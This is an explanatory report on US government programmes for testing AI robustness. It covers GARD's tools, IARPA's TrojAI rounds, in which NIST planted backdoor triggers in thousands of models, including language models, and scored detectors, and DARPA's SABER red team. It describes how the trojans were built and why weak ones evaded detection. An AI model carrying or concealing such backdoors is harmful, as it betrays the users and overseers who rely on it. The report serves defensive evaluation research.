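
DARPA's Matt Turek suggested that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) could customise GARD's tools for military use, according to The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to ‘Trick’*. The CDAO already had a suitable programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for people who test AI across the Defense Department, including its contractors and laboratories. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* gives JATIC's funding period as fiscal years 2023 to 2029, which overlaps with the last part of GARD.

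IBM built the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART) for JATIC. DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* lists drones and surveillance among HEART's intended uses. HEART contains a selection of ART's attacks. Its documentation sorts them by whether they could work in the physical world, what kind of change they make, and whether they are white-box or black-box. HEART also records details of each assessment and has a visual interface for people who write little code.

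HEART follows MAITE, a set of rules for how JATIC's tools exchange models, data and results. MAITE extends the role of ART's wrapper from attacks to a whole family of testing tools, so a tester can load a model once, measure its ordinary accuracy with one tool and attack it with another. OpenTeams went further with Checkmaite, a single application that began as a way to bring all the JATIC tools together.

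Tools that follow common rules need continual updates. Safety's *Heart-library* lists HEART's releases up to early 2025, and three of them adapted the software to new versions of MAITE. The last of these also removed a limit of three object detector types, so testers could use HEART on more models.

These tools let people with less specialist knowledge run attacks. Checkmaite's users need no experience of the individual JATIC tools and may not be data scientists. That could lead to many more tests, but such users are less likely to notice when an attack is too weak or poorly suited to a defence. IBM's guides, which are based on the experience of expert testers, should help with ordinary cases, but an unfamiliar defence would still need a specialist.

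*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked for a system that could test AI from any contractor. The system must run automated red-teaming with hostile prompts, audit AI agents, and measure how well people and AI work together. Checkmaite was built for image classifiers and object detectors, so it covers only a small part of these requirements.

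### Who maintains the tools in 2026

ART is in the best condition of the three software projects. IBM moved it to a branch of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, in July 2020. IBM's team leads the development, according to IBM Research's undated page *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, so IBM probably still bears much of the cost. People from 126 organisations have contributed, but only three active maintainers can approve changes, according to the Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* in October 2026. The median response time is 30 days. The foundation rates the project's health as "Fair", and the pace of development lowers the score.

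Many people still use the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* package. The download tracker pepy.tech recorded 27,716 downloads in 30 days around June 2026, although some came from automated systems. The latest version, 1.20.1, was 11 months old by then.

In 2025 the library's maintainers dropped support for two old machine-learning frameworks and any attacks that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Anyone who wants to repeat an early test with one of those attacks must now use an old copy of the software or rewrite the attack.

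Neglect can also make the testing software dangerous to use. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), published in the US government's vulnerability database in May, describes a flaw in an add-on component of ART that could let a malicious model file run an attacker's code on the tester's computer. Red Hat's *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as "high" and still listed no fixed version in July. The flaw affects only that component, but testers routinely load other people's models.

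Armory has fared worse. Two Six stopped work on the original testbed in 2024, as GARD ended. Socket's *Deprecation Notice* reproduces the developers' advice that only GARD's contracted teams should use the original and that everyone else should switch to armory-library, a rewrite that DARPA and JATIC helped pay for. Thirty-five people have contributed code to the project, but only three did so in the latest year that Ecosyste.ms counted. DepScope's *armory-library* showed three downloads a week in May 2026, and the latest version number, 24.6.1, suggests a release in mid-2024.

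IBM develops HEART, and JATIC is its main customer. Version 0.5.0 was available by March 2025 and was still the latest in the *heart-library* listing on Libraries.io that September. It is unclear whether IBM has updated it since.

The difference between ART and Armory probably has much to do with who needed them. ART had users and IBM's sponsorship before GARD, and DARPA's money helped improve a library that IBM had its own reasons to keep. Two Six built Armory to run GARD's evaluations, and most of the demand for it ended with the programme. Releasing the code let others maintain it but gave nobody a budget or an obligation to do so.

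HEART and armory-library gained a second government customer in the CDAO, but that office has been changing too. In August 2025 it lost its direct reporting line to the deputy secretary of defense, which some analysts saw as a possible sign of less focus on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. MeriTalk reported that many of its leaders and technical staff had left. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. JATIC's planned funding lasts until fiscal year 2029, after which another organisation may have to pay for the tools.

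## TrojAI, 2019 to 2026: government evaluators make the attacks

TrojAI began at about the same time as GARD, but its evaluators made the attacks themselves instead of testing defences with attacks that other researchers had already published. They trained thousands of AI models, planted trojans in about half of them, and asked contracted defence teams to work out which models had trojans. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the programme.

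In TrojAI, government evaluators make the attacks because someone has to build the models and record which ones are trojaned before anyone can score a trojan detector. Anyone who knows what a stop sign looks like can tell whether stickers have fooled a classifier, but a trojaned classifier gives correct answers until its input contains the trigger, so usually only the people who planted the trojan know it is there.

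### The plan and the teams

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) set out IARPA's plan. The plan starts from a customer who has bought or downloaded a finished AI model and wants to know whether it is safe to use. The customer can examine the model's code and internal settings but not its training data. Securing that data is impractical because modern datasets are too large to check and many developers adapt models that someone else trained. The contracted teams therefore had to write detectors, which are programs that inspect a model and give the probability that it has a trojan.

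The call ruled out several methods, including examining records of the model's training, comparing the model with a known clean copy, and leaving the final judgement to a person. It also ruled out inventing new kinds of trojan, although the tests could include any that other researchers published. This resembles GARD's published-attacks rule, but the test teams still designed their own triggers.

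The Army Research Office told bidders that the winning teams would work together, not compete. Bidders who reached the final stage would receive each other's concept papers, without the budgets, so that they could team up. The winners would then meet weekly and share a Slack workspace. But IARPA also wanted a public leaderboard, so the teams had to share their methods while trying to beat each other's scores.

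The call was for two years of work. Work began in 2020 and IARPA extended it in 2022, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The second phase covered more kinds of AI and added mitigation, which means repairing a trojaned model. The contracted teams finished in December 2024.

IARPA's *TrojAI* web page lists four lead contractors: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the government contractor Peraton, and the research institute SRI International. Researchers from universities including Purdue, Indiana and Boston worked with them.

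The page also names four test partners. The credits and copyright notices in the final report suggest how they divided the work.

| Test partner | Likely share of the work |
|---|---|
| NIST | Trained models, ran the test servers and leaderboard, and calculated the scores |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) | Built trojaned agents that play simple games or steer a simulated vehicle |
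| Software Engineering Institute (SEI), Carnegie Mellon University | Studied direct editing of a model's internal settings, and trojans that work only some of the time |
| Sandia National Laboratories | Helped to analyse the submitted detectors |

The evidence is strongest for NIST, whose role Reese and colleagues describe in detail. APL was also involved early, since *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes TrojAI as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and APL. An APL researcher had already trained a copy of a popular vision model to label anyone wearing a certain trigger as a teddy bear, which took hours, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*. Sandia's share is the hardest to identify. Seven of its staff co-wrote the final report, and the test teams jointly studied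 how sensitive the detectors were to their settings and whether combining several detectors helped.

The test partners therefore did almost every job except defence. They made the attacks, ran the common software and scored the results. They also stood in for the system owner, because they trained the models specially for the tests.

### How NIST built a round

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with a task, a set of clean and trojaned models, and a leaderboard. Reese and colleagues list 27 rounds with 19,264 models in total.

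Round 1, from June 2020, resembled the road-sign example. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the models sorted invented traffic signs into five types. NIST pasted the signs onto photographs of roads and varied the weather, viewing angle and background. It poisoned the trojaned models' training data, using a coloured polygon on the sign as the trigger.

NIST chose the trojans as a designed experiment, in which researchers deliberately vary a few factors so that they can separate their effects. Round 1 had three main factors:

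- the model's architecture, or internal design, with three options
- the size of the trigger, about 6% or 20% of the sign
- the share of pictures with the trigger among the training pictures for the target label, about 10% or 50%

These give 12 combinations. NIST varied the factors independently so that it could tell, for example, whether trigger size or architecture made a trojan hard to find. It also recorded features that it set at random, such as the polygon's colour and number of sides. None of the three main factors strongly predicted which trojans the detectors would miss.

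A clean model can look trojaned if it often confuses two kinds of sign, or if a small patch happens to fool it. The test teams therefore wanted models that were accurate and hard to fool with ordinary adversarial attacks, and every Round 1 model had to be more than 99% accurate. In many rounds, the test teams also trained models on correctly labelled images that showed the trigger on objects the trojan was not meant to affect. A model trained this way might misread a stop sign with a red polygon but read every other sign correctly, with or without the polygon. A detector had to find the right combination of sign and trigger.

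Later triggers were more varied:

- In some image rounds, a colour filter over the whole picture acted as the trigger, so a detector that searched for a small patch would miss it.
- In object detection, a patch on one zebra could make the model overlook that zebra and still find the rest of the herd.
- One game-playing agent normally avoided lava on its way to a goal, but entered the lava after seeing five lava squares in the shape of a cross. The pattern could occur naturally in the game, so an attacker would not have to tamper with what the agent saw.
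- Some language models answered a question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for an invented product.

The test teams' first trojans for language models were easy to find. The teams taught models to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed answer, but a model trained on "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it was given the word "mercury". The advertisements used in the second attempt avoided part of this problem because the model composed new ones to suit each question.

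NIST could also make a round harder by trying existing detectors on its own models first. For a round on Android malware, the best existing method did fairly well overall but much worse against one way of choosing triggers. NIST's *License* allowed its staff to use the contracted teams' submissions to design later rounds. NIST could therefore make trojans harder for earlier detectors to find, but it did not build a new set of trojans against each detector, as a fully adaptive attack would require.

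### Which models got in

A trojaned model had to do its ordinary job well and respond reliably to its trigger. In a 2023 question-answering round, the models needed an F1 score above 0.75 on ordinary text, and trojaned models also needed to exceed 0.75 for producing the attacker's answer. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the expected one. In an April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the models had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 0.25.

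These thresholds kept broken models out of the tests, but they also excluded many trojans that worked only occasionally. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work 95% of the time.

The test teams had 28,235 models left over, more than they used. Some had failed the thresholds and others were spares. In the Android malware round, they used 360 models and had 5,469 left over.

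NIST divided the accepted models into up to three sets. The training set was public and came with the answers, so teams could build and tune their detectors on it. The hidden test set determined the official score. A second hidden set, the holdout set, showed whether a detector was tuned too closely to the test set. The sizes of the sets changed greatly over the programme.

| Round | Training | Test | Holdout |
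|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment in text, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | None |
| Repair of language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | None |

The test teams deliberately reduced the training sets because they wanted detectors that could work with very few example models. A customer with one suspicious model is unlikely to have 1,000 similar ones already known to be clean or trojaned.

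Where possible, the test teams trained each model from scratch, starting from different random settings. This was too expensive for language models, so they made small changes to existing public models instead. That makes detection easier for some methods, which can compare the altered model with the original and look for anything odd in the difference.

### The sealed test, step by step

Contracted teams and outsiders used the same procedure, which NIST's *Submission* and Reese and colleagues describe:

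1. The team registers and names a contact at its institution.
2. It packages its detector in a container. NIST provides a working example to copy.
3. It uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account. NIST's server checks for new files about every 10 minutes.
4. The team can first send the container to a "smoke-test" server, which checks that it runs. In Round 1 this server used only two models, both from the public training set.
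5. For an official score, the team submits the container to the evaluation server. NIST copies it onto a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is isolated from the rest of the system, with no network connection.
6. The server gives the detector one hidden model at a time. For each, the detector returns a number from 0 (certainly clean) to 1 (certainly trojaned). If it runs out of time, NIST enters 0.5 for the missing answers.
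7. NIST compares the answers with its own record and posts the score on the public leaderboard.

NIST's *System Architecture* gives a limit of 30 minutes on the smoke-test server and 36 hours on the evaluation server. A team could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, depending on the queue.

Frequent resubmission weakens the secrecy of a sealed test because a team can change its detector, check the new score and keep whatever helped. After enough attempts, the detector may work better on the test models than on others of the same kind, which the holdout set was meant to reveal.

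According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), NIST ran five containers from four teams on the holdout set when the round closed. All five had met the target on the test set, and three, from two teams, met it again on the holdout set. NIST concluded that the participants had not collectively overfitted. That was reasonable, since the other two teams missed by margins small enough to be due to chance. The language-model rounds in 2024 had no holdout set to check for overfitting.

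### How NIST scored the detectors

The first main score was cross entropy, which penalises a detector according to how much probability it gave to the wrong answer. If a detector gives a model probability p of being trojaned, the penalty is:

- −ln(p) if the model is trojaned
- −ln(1 − p) if the model is clean

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores about 0.693. The Round 1 target was 0.3465, half of that.

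Cross entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.99 probability of containing a trojan, the loss is about 4.6. At 0.9 the loss is 2.3, although most users would treat both answers as a warning. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

IARPA later made ROC-AUC the main metric. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The change let teams concentrate on telling the models apart, but ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector ranks them. A detector that gave every clean model 0.90 and every trojaned model 0.91 would score 1, but a customer with a single model would need to know the threshold to use it.

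Both scores depend on NIST's record being correct. In Round 1, because of a software bug, two of the 100 test models were labelled "poisoned" but had no trigger. If a detector correctly judged them clean and gave each a 0.01 probability of being poisoned, both answers would count as confident errors and add about 0.09 to its average, over a quarter of the target score. NIST later listed the faulty models and advised against using them.

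NIST's *Results* also warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset in that round and does not measure a detector's general quality.

### Repairing a trojaned model

IARPA added repair to the programme in 2022, but the two repair rounds did not take place until 2024, one on image classifiers and one on language models. A team's software received a model, sometimes with a few sample inputs but with no indication of whether it was trojaned, and returned a changed model. NIST then tested that model on ordinary inputs and on inputs with the trigger.

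The main score, Fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removed by the share of ordinary accuracy that the model kept:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 18% has reduced it by 80%. If the repair also lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the model keeps 90% of its accuracy, so Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For language models, NIST used the MMLU score in place of accuracy.

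A customer who repairs every model as a precaution will also damage some clean ones. Fidelity does not measure this damage, because a clean model has no planted attack to remove. The leaderboard therefore listed the accuracy of repaired clean models separately.

### Why teams could not take the test home

NIST kept the hidden models instead of sending them to the contracted teams and asking for answers, which would have let researchers supervise their own software. Reese and colleagues give two main reasons. With access to the models, researchers could have stepped in by hand or even solved the problem themselves, when the aim was an automatic detector. They could also have learned about the trojans by feeding inputs to the models and studying the outputs.

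Both reasons make sense for a contest between programs, but less so for an intelligence agency examining one important model, because the agency could assign analysts to work alongside the software. TrojAI's scores do not show how well analysts and software would do together.

The sealed test also took a lot of work to run and to enter. Research software often needs its developer on hand to fix it, but these detectors had to run unattended on a government machine. From Round 9, teams also had to expose the settings they had tuned and provide a mode in which the detector could learn from a new set of models. These requirements made the detectors more useful to other people but added engineering work.

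Finding faults was slow because, after each correction, a team had to rebuild and upload the container, then wait for the server to detect it and the leaderboard to update. If a detector failed only on the hidden models, the cause was harder to find, because NIST suppressed the detector's log messages to stop them from leaking information about those models.

NIST also had to run code that it did not fully trust. It did not inspect the containers, so it relied on isolated virtual machines and a contact at each team's institution. Its security policy allowed no incoming connections, so the server had to keep checking Google Drive for submissions, which caused some of the delay.

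### What the public received

NIST made the training models and their answers public while a round was open and released the hidden sets later. When it announced the end of Round 1 on 3 August 2020, it said that the test and holdout models would soon follow, probably no earlier than 10 August, and offered earlier access by email. Releasing the hidden sets let outsiders check the results and study the trojans, but those models could no longer serve as a secret test.

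By September 2023 the public could download more than 14,000 models, according to NIST's *Spotlight* (2023). In May 2025 NIST released the leftover models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) says these may be poorly trained, but they include the weaker trojans that the thresholds had excluded. NIST also published its testing software and an example container. The final report is dated January 2026.

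Anyone could enter the contest, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers were less involved than IARPA had hoped. The work needed to submit a detector probably discouraged some of them. Outsiders had no contract to pay for this work, and they could download the models and publish their own results without entering.

The Alan Turing Institute in Britain had no part in TrojAI but used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents, Reese told SIGNAL Media for *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Reese also said that much of the data had become a standard resource for research on trojan attacks. The datasets seem to have attracted more outside interest than the leaderboard did.

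## What TrojAI's results show about tests built by the evaluator

A detector that does well on TrojAI's leaderboard can find trojans that NIST and its partners planted, but a customer would want to know whether it can also find trojans planted by someone else. IARPA had the test teams analyse the submissions after each round to determine when detectors succeed, and Reese and colleagues published the results in the programme's final report. The test teams were therefore examining their own tests, but several of their findings are unflattering.

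### What the scores measure

Most of the later analyses use ROC-AUC, where 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Five trojaned models and five clean ones can be paired in 25 ways, and a detector that gives the trojaned model the higher score in 20 of those pairs has a ROC-AUC of 0.8.

The earlier analyses use cross entropy, where lower is better and the target was about 0.35. The choice of measure can determine which detector ranks first. In Round 12, a detector that output only 0 or 0.92 had the round's best cross entropy (0.147) and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another detector from the same team, which output a wider range of values, had a worse cross entropy (0.244) but the round's best ROC-AUC (0.992).

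### Detectors on another round's models

The test teams looked for overfitted detectors, which have memorised the models they were trained on, and over-specialised detectors, which work on new models from their own round but not on models from other rounds.

The test teams checked for over-specialisation by running detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. The task was the same in each round, and each round's best detector had beaten the target on the official test, with a cross entropy between 0.30 and 0.32. The table shows the results for some of the leading groups' detectors.

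| Group and the round it entered | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue and Rutgers, August 2020 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| SRI, August 2020 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| UC San Diego, December 2020 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Purdue and Rutgers, December 2020 | Good | Good | Poor |
| SRI, February 2021 | Poor | Poor | Good |
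| Purdue and Rutgers, February 2021 | Good | Fair | Good |

The Purdue and Rutgers group's detectors worked on more rounds over time, which the test teams counted as a success for the programme. But even this group's December detectors did poorly on the models NIST released two months later. Passing one round was weak evidence that a detector would pass the next, although the same evaluator had built both rounds.

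To check for overfitting, the test teams ran the February 2021 detectors on that round's 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the test and holdout models, which were hidden. For example, three early submissions from Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets. The group's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the target.

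In the cases they examined, the test teams did not find detectors doing much better on the test set than on the holdout set. This suggests that the detectors' developers were not learning details of the test set through repeated submissions. But NIST made the holdout models the same way as the test models, so a detector that recognised only that round's style of trojan would pass on both.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

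NIST's admission thresholds excluded many trojans that work only occasionally, but an attacker could still use them. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can use it 10 times, the chance of at least one success is about 97%. A weaker trojan also needs fewer poisoned training examples, so it may be harder to detect. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) tested this by running existing detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out of the official sets.

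One test used the August 2023 question-answering round. The official trojaned models had all passed a 0.75 threshold for producing the attacker's answer. The SEI replaced them with NIST's leftover models, which mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and never above 0.6. Because leftover models may be poorly trained, the SEI kept only those that still answered ordinary questions well. It then ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so in this round the official score was a good guide to performance on much weaker trojans.

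For the April 2024 language-model round, the SEI examined 40 models and found 12 that passed the general-knowledge test but whose triggers all fell below the 95% success rate that NIST had required. It then ran each team's best detector on those 12. Four of the detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

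The admission threshold therefore determined what a perfect score meant. In April 2024, a score of 1.0 meant that a detector could tell clean models from models with highly reliable triggers, but a customer might have read it as meaning that the detector could find trojans in general. Detectors that coped with weaker trojans and one that did not all scored 1.0, so the customer could not have used the scores to choose between them.

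Attack strength may not fully explain the difference between the two rounds. In the language-model round, "weaker" meant anything below 95%, so those trojans may have worked more often than the ones in the question-answering test, yet some detectors did much worse on them.

Another SEI experiment suggests a different cause. The SEI trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a language model's internal activity, when a known trojan was active. It used 40 of the 209 models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round, including some that NIST had left out. The classifiers averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 on models whose poisoned training examples placed the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 on models where the response could come anywhere later in the text. Among trojans built the same way, the success rate was much more weakly related to the classifiers' scores.

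This evidence is only indirect, because the SEI's classifiers had labelled examples of each trigger and TrojAI's detectors did not. But it raises the possibility that the 95% threshold favoured one way of building trojans, and that some detectors had learned to find only trojans built that way.

### What 12 models can show

The official test set for the April 2024 round also had only 12 models. If six were clean and six trojaned, there would be 36 pairs of one clean and one trojaned model. A detector that ranked one trojaned model below all the clean ones, but made no other mistakes, would get six pairs wrong and score 0.83 instead of 1.0. A detector that guessed at random would score between 0.17 and 0.83 about 95% of the time. Only one random ranking in 924 would get a perfect score, so a perfect score would be unlikely to be luck, but a middling score would be very weak evidence that a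 detector worked.

The SEI's result still shows that a perfect official score does not guarantee success on weaker trojans. It does not show how often detectors fail, or how weak a trojan must be before they do. All four detectors were tested on the same 12 models, so their results are not independent. NIST built the official test models from one family, Llama 2, so the results may not apply to other families. The test teams left this round out of their wider study of what makes trojans hard to find, because 12 models were too few to separate the effects of 16 recorded factors.

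A larger test in October 2024 used 136 hidden language models, and no detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The detectors' cross entropy was above 1.0, so they would have done better by answering 0.5 every time. The test teams had apparently replaced the trojans' fixed responses with ones that varied with the question, such as the advertisements for invented products. The two rounds also differed in other ways, so the new trojans may not explain the whole drop. Still, the perfect scores from April were a poor guide to how well detectors would find trojans that the same evaluator built six months later.

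### Clean models that look trojaned

A model can have a weakness that nobody planted. A classifier that sorts satellite photographs by type of site might learn to associate sports pitches with schools because few military bases in its training data had them. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a football pitch on it. TrojAI's researchers called such weaknesses "natural trojans", although some preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intended them.

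These weaknesses make it harder to define a correct answer. NIST labels a model clean if nobody poisoned it. If a detector finds a pattern that reliably fools such a model, the scorer counts that as a false alarm, even though a customer might want the warning.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In Round 5, they were 36 of the 252 clean models. Half of those 36 were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, although the round used 11 collections.

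In some rounds, the misjudged models also tended to have received stronger adversarial training. The test teams had used this training partly to prevent false alarms, but APL's findings suggest that it may have caused some. A separate APL analysis linked adversarial training to how well detectors found real trojans. Neither study proved that the training caused these effects, but together they suggest that an evaluator's technical choices can unintentionally affect scores.

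APL then tested whether natural weaknesses were as serious as planted ones. It searched for small patches that would fool the clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11. On trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool, and no patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. APL concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to be distorting the scores.

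That conclusion is convincing for Round 11, but Round 11 made it unusually easy to reach. Only one of its 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the best detectors. The same experiment on Round 5, which had 36 misjudged models, would have been a harder test, although Round 5 used text and APL's method was for images. The comparison also depends on the admission threshold. Natural weaknesses look like a different class of problem partly because NIST chose planted triggers that hardly ever failed. Many natural weaknesses would look much like a trojan that works 30% of the time.

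### From one kind of AI to another

Reese and colleagues report that methods that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do substantial work each time they moved to a new kind of AI. No score directly measures how well methods transfer, because a detector written for image classifiers usually cannot run on a language model.

The test teams' later analysis allows a rough comparison between rounds. They counted a detector as good if its ROC-AUC was at least 0.85 and its cross entropy was below 0.5. Seventeen detectors met this standard in a 2024 round on agents that play a memory game, but none did in a round on Windows malware a month earlier or in the October 2024 language-model round.

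The two main methods have different limits:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal settings. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has known examples to learn from. In large models, the traces of a trojan can be too faint to stand out.
- Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI, especially as models grew, but it needs much more computation.

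Detectors' accuracy also depended on how the evaluator had trained the models. In the Windows malware round, the five best detectors were right 61% of the time on models trained with a low learning rate (in smaller steps) and 50% of the time on the rest. An outside attacker would have no reason to use NIST's settings, so even a detector that had seen the right kind of trojan might do worse on a model trained elsewhere.

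### The official lessons

Reese and colleagues end with a list of lessons that mixes advice on running tests with findings about trojans. On organising tests, they conclude that:

- Sealed testing was crucial, because it let the test teams try out triggers and types of model that the detectors' authors had never seen.
- Good test models became harder to produce as AI models grew.
- Cross entropy was not enough as the main score.
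- Detectors easily overfitted to the training data or to features of a particular round. Teams reduced this by reusing models from earlier rounds, but did not eliminate it.
- Several defence teams are better than one. For the December 2020 image round, the test teams combined 17 detectors from three groups and got a cross entropy of 0.148. Combinations of detectors from a single group were worse by between 0.08 and 0.23.

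On trojans and detectors, the main lessons are that:

- Attackers can plant trojans in almost any kind of AI, and large models that do simple jobs have the most room to hide them.
- Detectors can work with few or no examples of trojaned models, though this is harder. One successful method trains copies of the suspect model and looks for differences between the copies and the original.
- Clean models can behave like trojaned ones and cause false alarms.
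- Some repair methods are promising, but none can guarantee that a trojan has gone.

The last point is clearest in the results for repairing language models. In a leaderboard snapshot from the end of the programme, the entry that suppressed the triggers most still left them working about 40% of the time. It also reduced the models' score on the general-knowledge test to the level of guessing.

The lessons do not include admission thresholds, although the SEI's experiment in the same report is a good reason to add them. A simple remedy would be to publish each detector's results separately for strong and weak trojans.

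### Would a separate attack team have found the gaps sooner?

TrojAI had no attack team whose job was to make detectors fail. The SEI tested weak trojans on detectors from 2024, the programme's last year and about four years after Round 1, so the defence teams had little time to respond. An attack team that earned credit for every missed trojan would probably have tried weak trojans early on. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks and that their work on advanced attacks was limited.

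Other organisers have given attackers this incentive. Mazeika (2023) describes a trojan detection competition with a separate track for "evasive trojans", which are designed to escape detection. The final round tested the detectors against them.

The final report also contains an argument for using a wider range of attackers. If detectors from three groups work better together because the groups think differently, trojans from three groups should make a harder test for the same reason. The test teams measured the benefit of variety among defenders but did not test this for attackers.

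However, there is a good case for having a single source of test models. The question-answering result is easy to interpret because NIST trained both the strong and the weak trojans for the same round, and the SEI compared them with the same clean models. If an outside team had supplied the weak ones, it might have used different data and training settings. A detector could then have scored well by recognising which team made a model, without finding any trojans. To avoid this, every attack team would have to supply matching clean models, which would be expensive for language models. NIST's control was imperfect, as the effects of adversarial training show, but several teams working separately would probably have introduced more accidental differences.

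A separate attack team would not necessarily have solved the weak-trojan problem either. NIST had already trained models with weak trojans and left them out under its own rules. If it had applied the same rules to an attack team's models, it would have excluded the weak ones too. Changing the rules would have been cheaper than hiring another team. NIST could have added a small set of weak trojans to each round and reported those results separately.

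An attack team is easier to justify when it develops attacks that the evaluator would not otherwise use. SEI researchers developed a trojan that responds to a subject, such as computer science, instead of a particular word. TrojAI's language-model rounds used only fixed words and phrases as triggers, so the leaderboard never measured whether a detector could find a trojan with no fixed trigger.

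## SABER, 2025 and 2026: attack teams and government in one red team

SABER pays companies to invent attacks, which neither GARD nor TrojAI did. It has no defence team, and its government evaluators work alongside the attackers.

The programme is arranged this way because DARPA mainly wants it to produce a red team, with tools and tested tactics, that the Pentagon can copy. The programme's manager, Bastian, told bidders in March 2025 that the Pentagon already had established stages for testing the cybersecurity of its systems, in which testers first look for weaknesses with the owner's cooperation and later attack as an enemy would. For AI, Bastian said, the Pentagon had no adequate tools, no tested tactics, no test grounds and no guidelines for certifying a red team.

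The red team targets self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER* web page. These machines use AI to interpret sensor data. The programme does not cover chatbots or other generative AI.

### Four teams, three of them attacking

| Team | SABER's name for it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Attack teams | TT1.1 | Develop attack techniques and help to use them |
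| Integrator | TT1.2 | Combines the techniques in one toolkit |
| System owners | TT2, or blue teams | Supply the vehicles and drones and support the experiments |
| Government team | TT3 | Plans the exercises, helps to develop techniques, leads on tactics, uses the tools and assesses the result |

The attack teams, the integrator and the government team form the AI red team. Companies and universities could bid only for the attack team and integrator roles.

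An attack team can specialise in one skill. When a bidder asked whether a group that knew only hacking would be competitive, DARPA said it definitely would, because the agency planned to assemble the red team from several winners with different skills. Besides hackers, DARPA wanted specialists in attacks using physical objects such as printed patterns, attacks on AI models, and electronic warfare, here meaning interference with sensors. Every technique has to work through the system's AI. For example, hacking into a vehicle to alter its vision model is within scope, but taking direct control of the steering is not.

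A company could bid to lead an attack team or to be the integrator, but not both. DARPA did not give a reason in its call for proposals. This rule means the integrator has no separate attack contract whose techniques it might favour when choosing what to put in the toolkit. The separation is only partial, because DARPA also expects the integrator to contribute new attack methods.

The system owners are existing research contractors of DARPA and other government bodies. One bidder asked a question that assumed the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road self-driving vehicles, and DARPA answered without confirming or correcting this. RACER would fit, because Bastian described the owner's aim as raising the vehicle's average speed over increasingly difficult terrain, and DARPA describes RACER's goals similarly. RACER has held its final experiment, at Fort Irwin in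 California, so its vehicles should be mature enough to test.

The government team has the most jobs, which Bastian's slides split into two parts. One part researches new techniques and tools. The other handles operations. It develops tactics, uses the tools against the vehicle or drone, and measures the effect, which puts attacking and assessing in the same part.

### Everyone in the red team shares everything

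Bidders asked what the attack teams and the integrator would give each other. DARPA answered in March 2025 that there would be "full sharing within the AI red team". The attack teams and the government team give the integrator everything they create, and the integrator shares everything it creates with both.

Sharing is necessary because an attack on a whole vehicle often needs several kinds of expertise. On a battlefield, unlike in most laboratory studies, the attacker must first gain access to the system. Breaking into a database of training pictures and tampering with them usefully take different skills, and a single team may not have both. DARPA wants the red team to combine such steps into a sequence, which official documents call an "AI kill chain".

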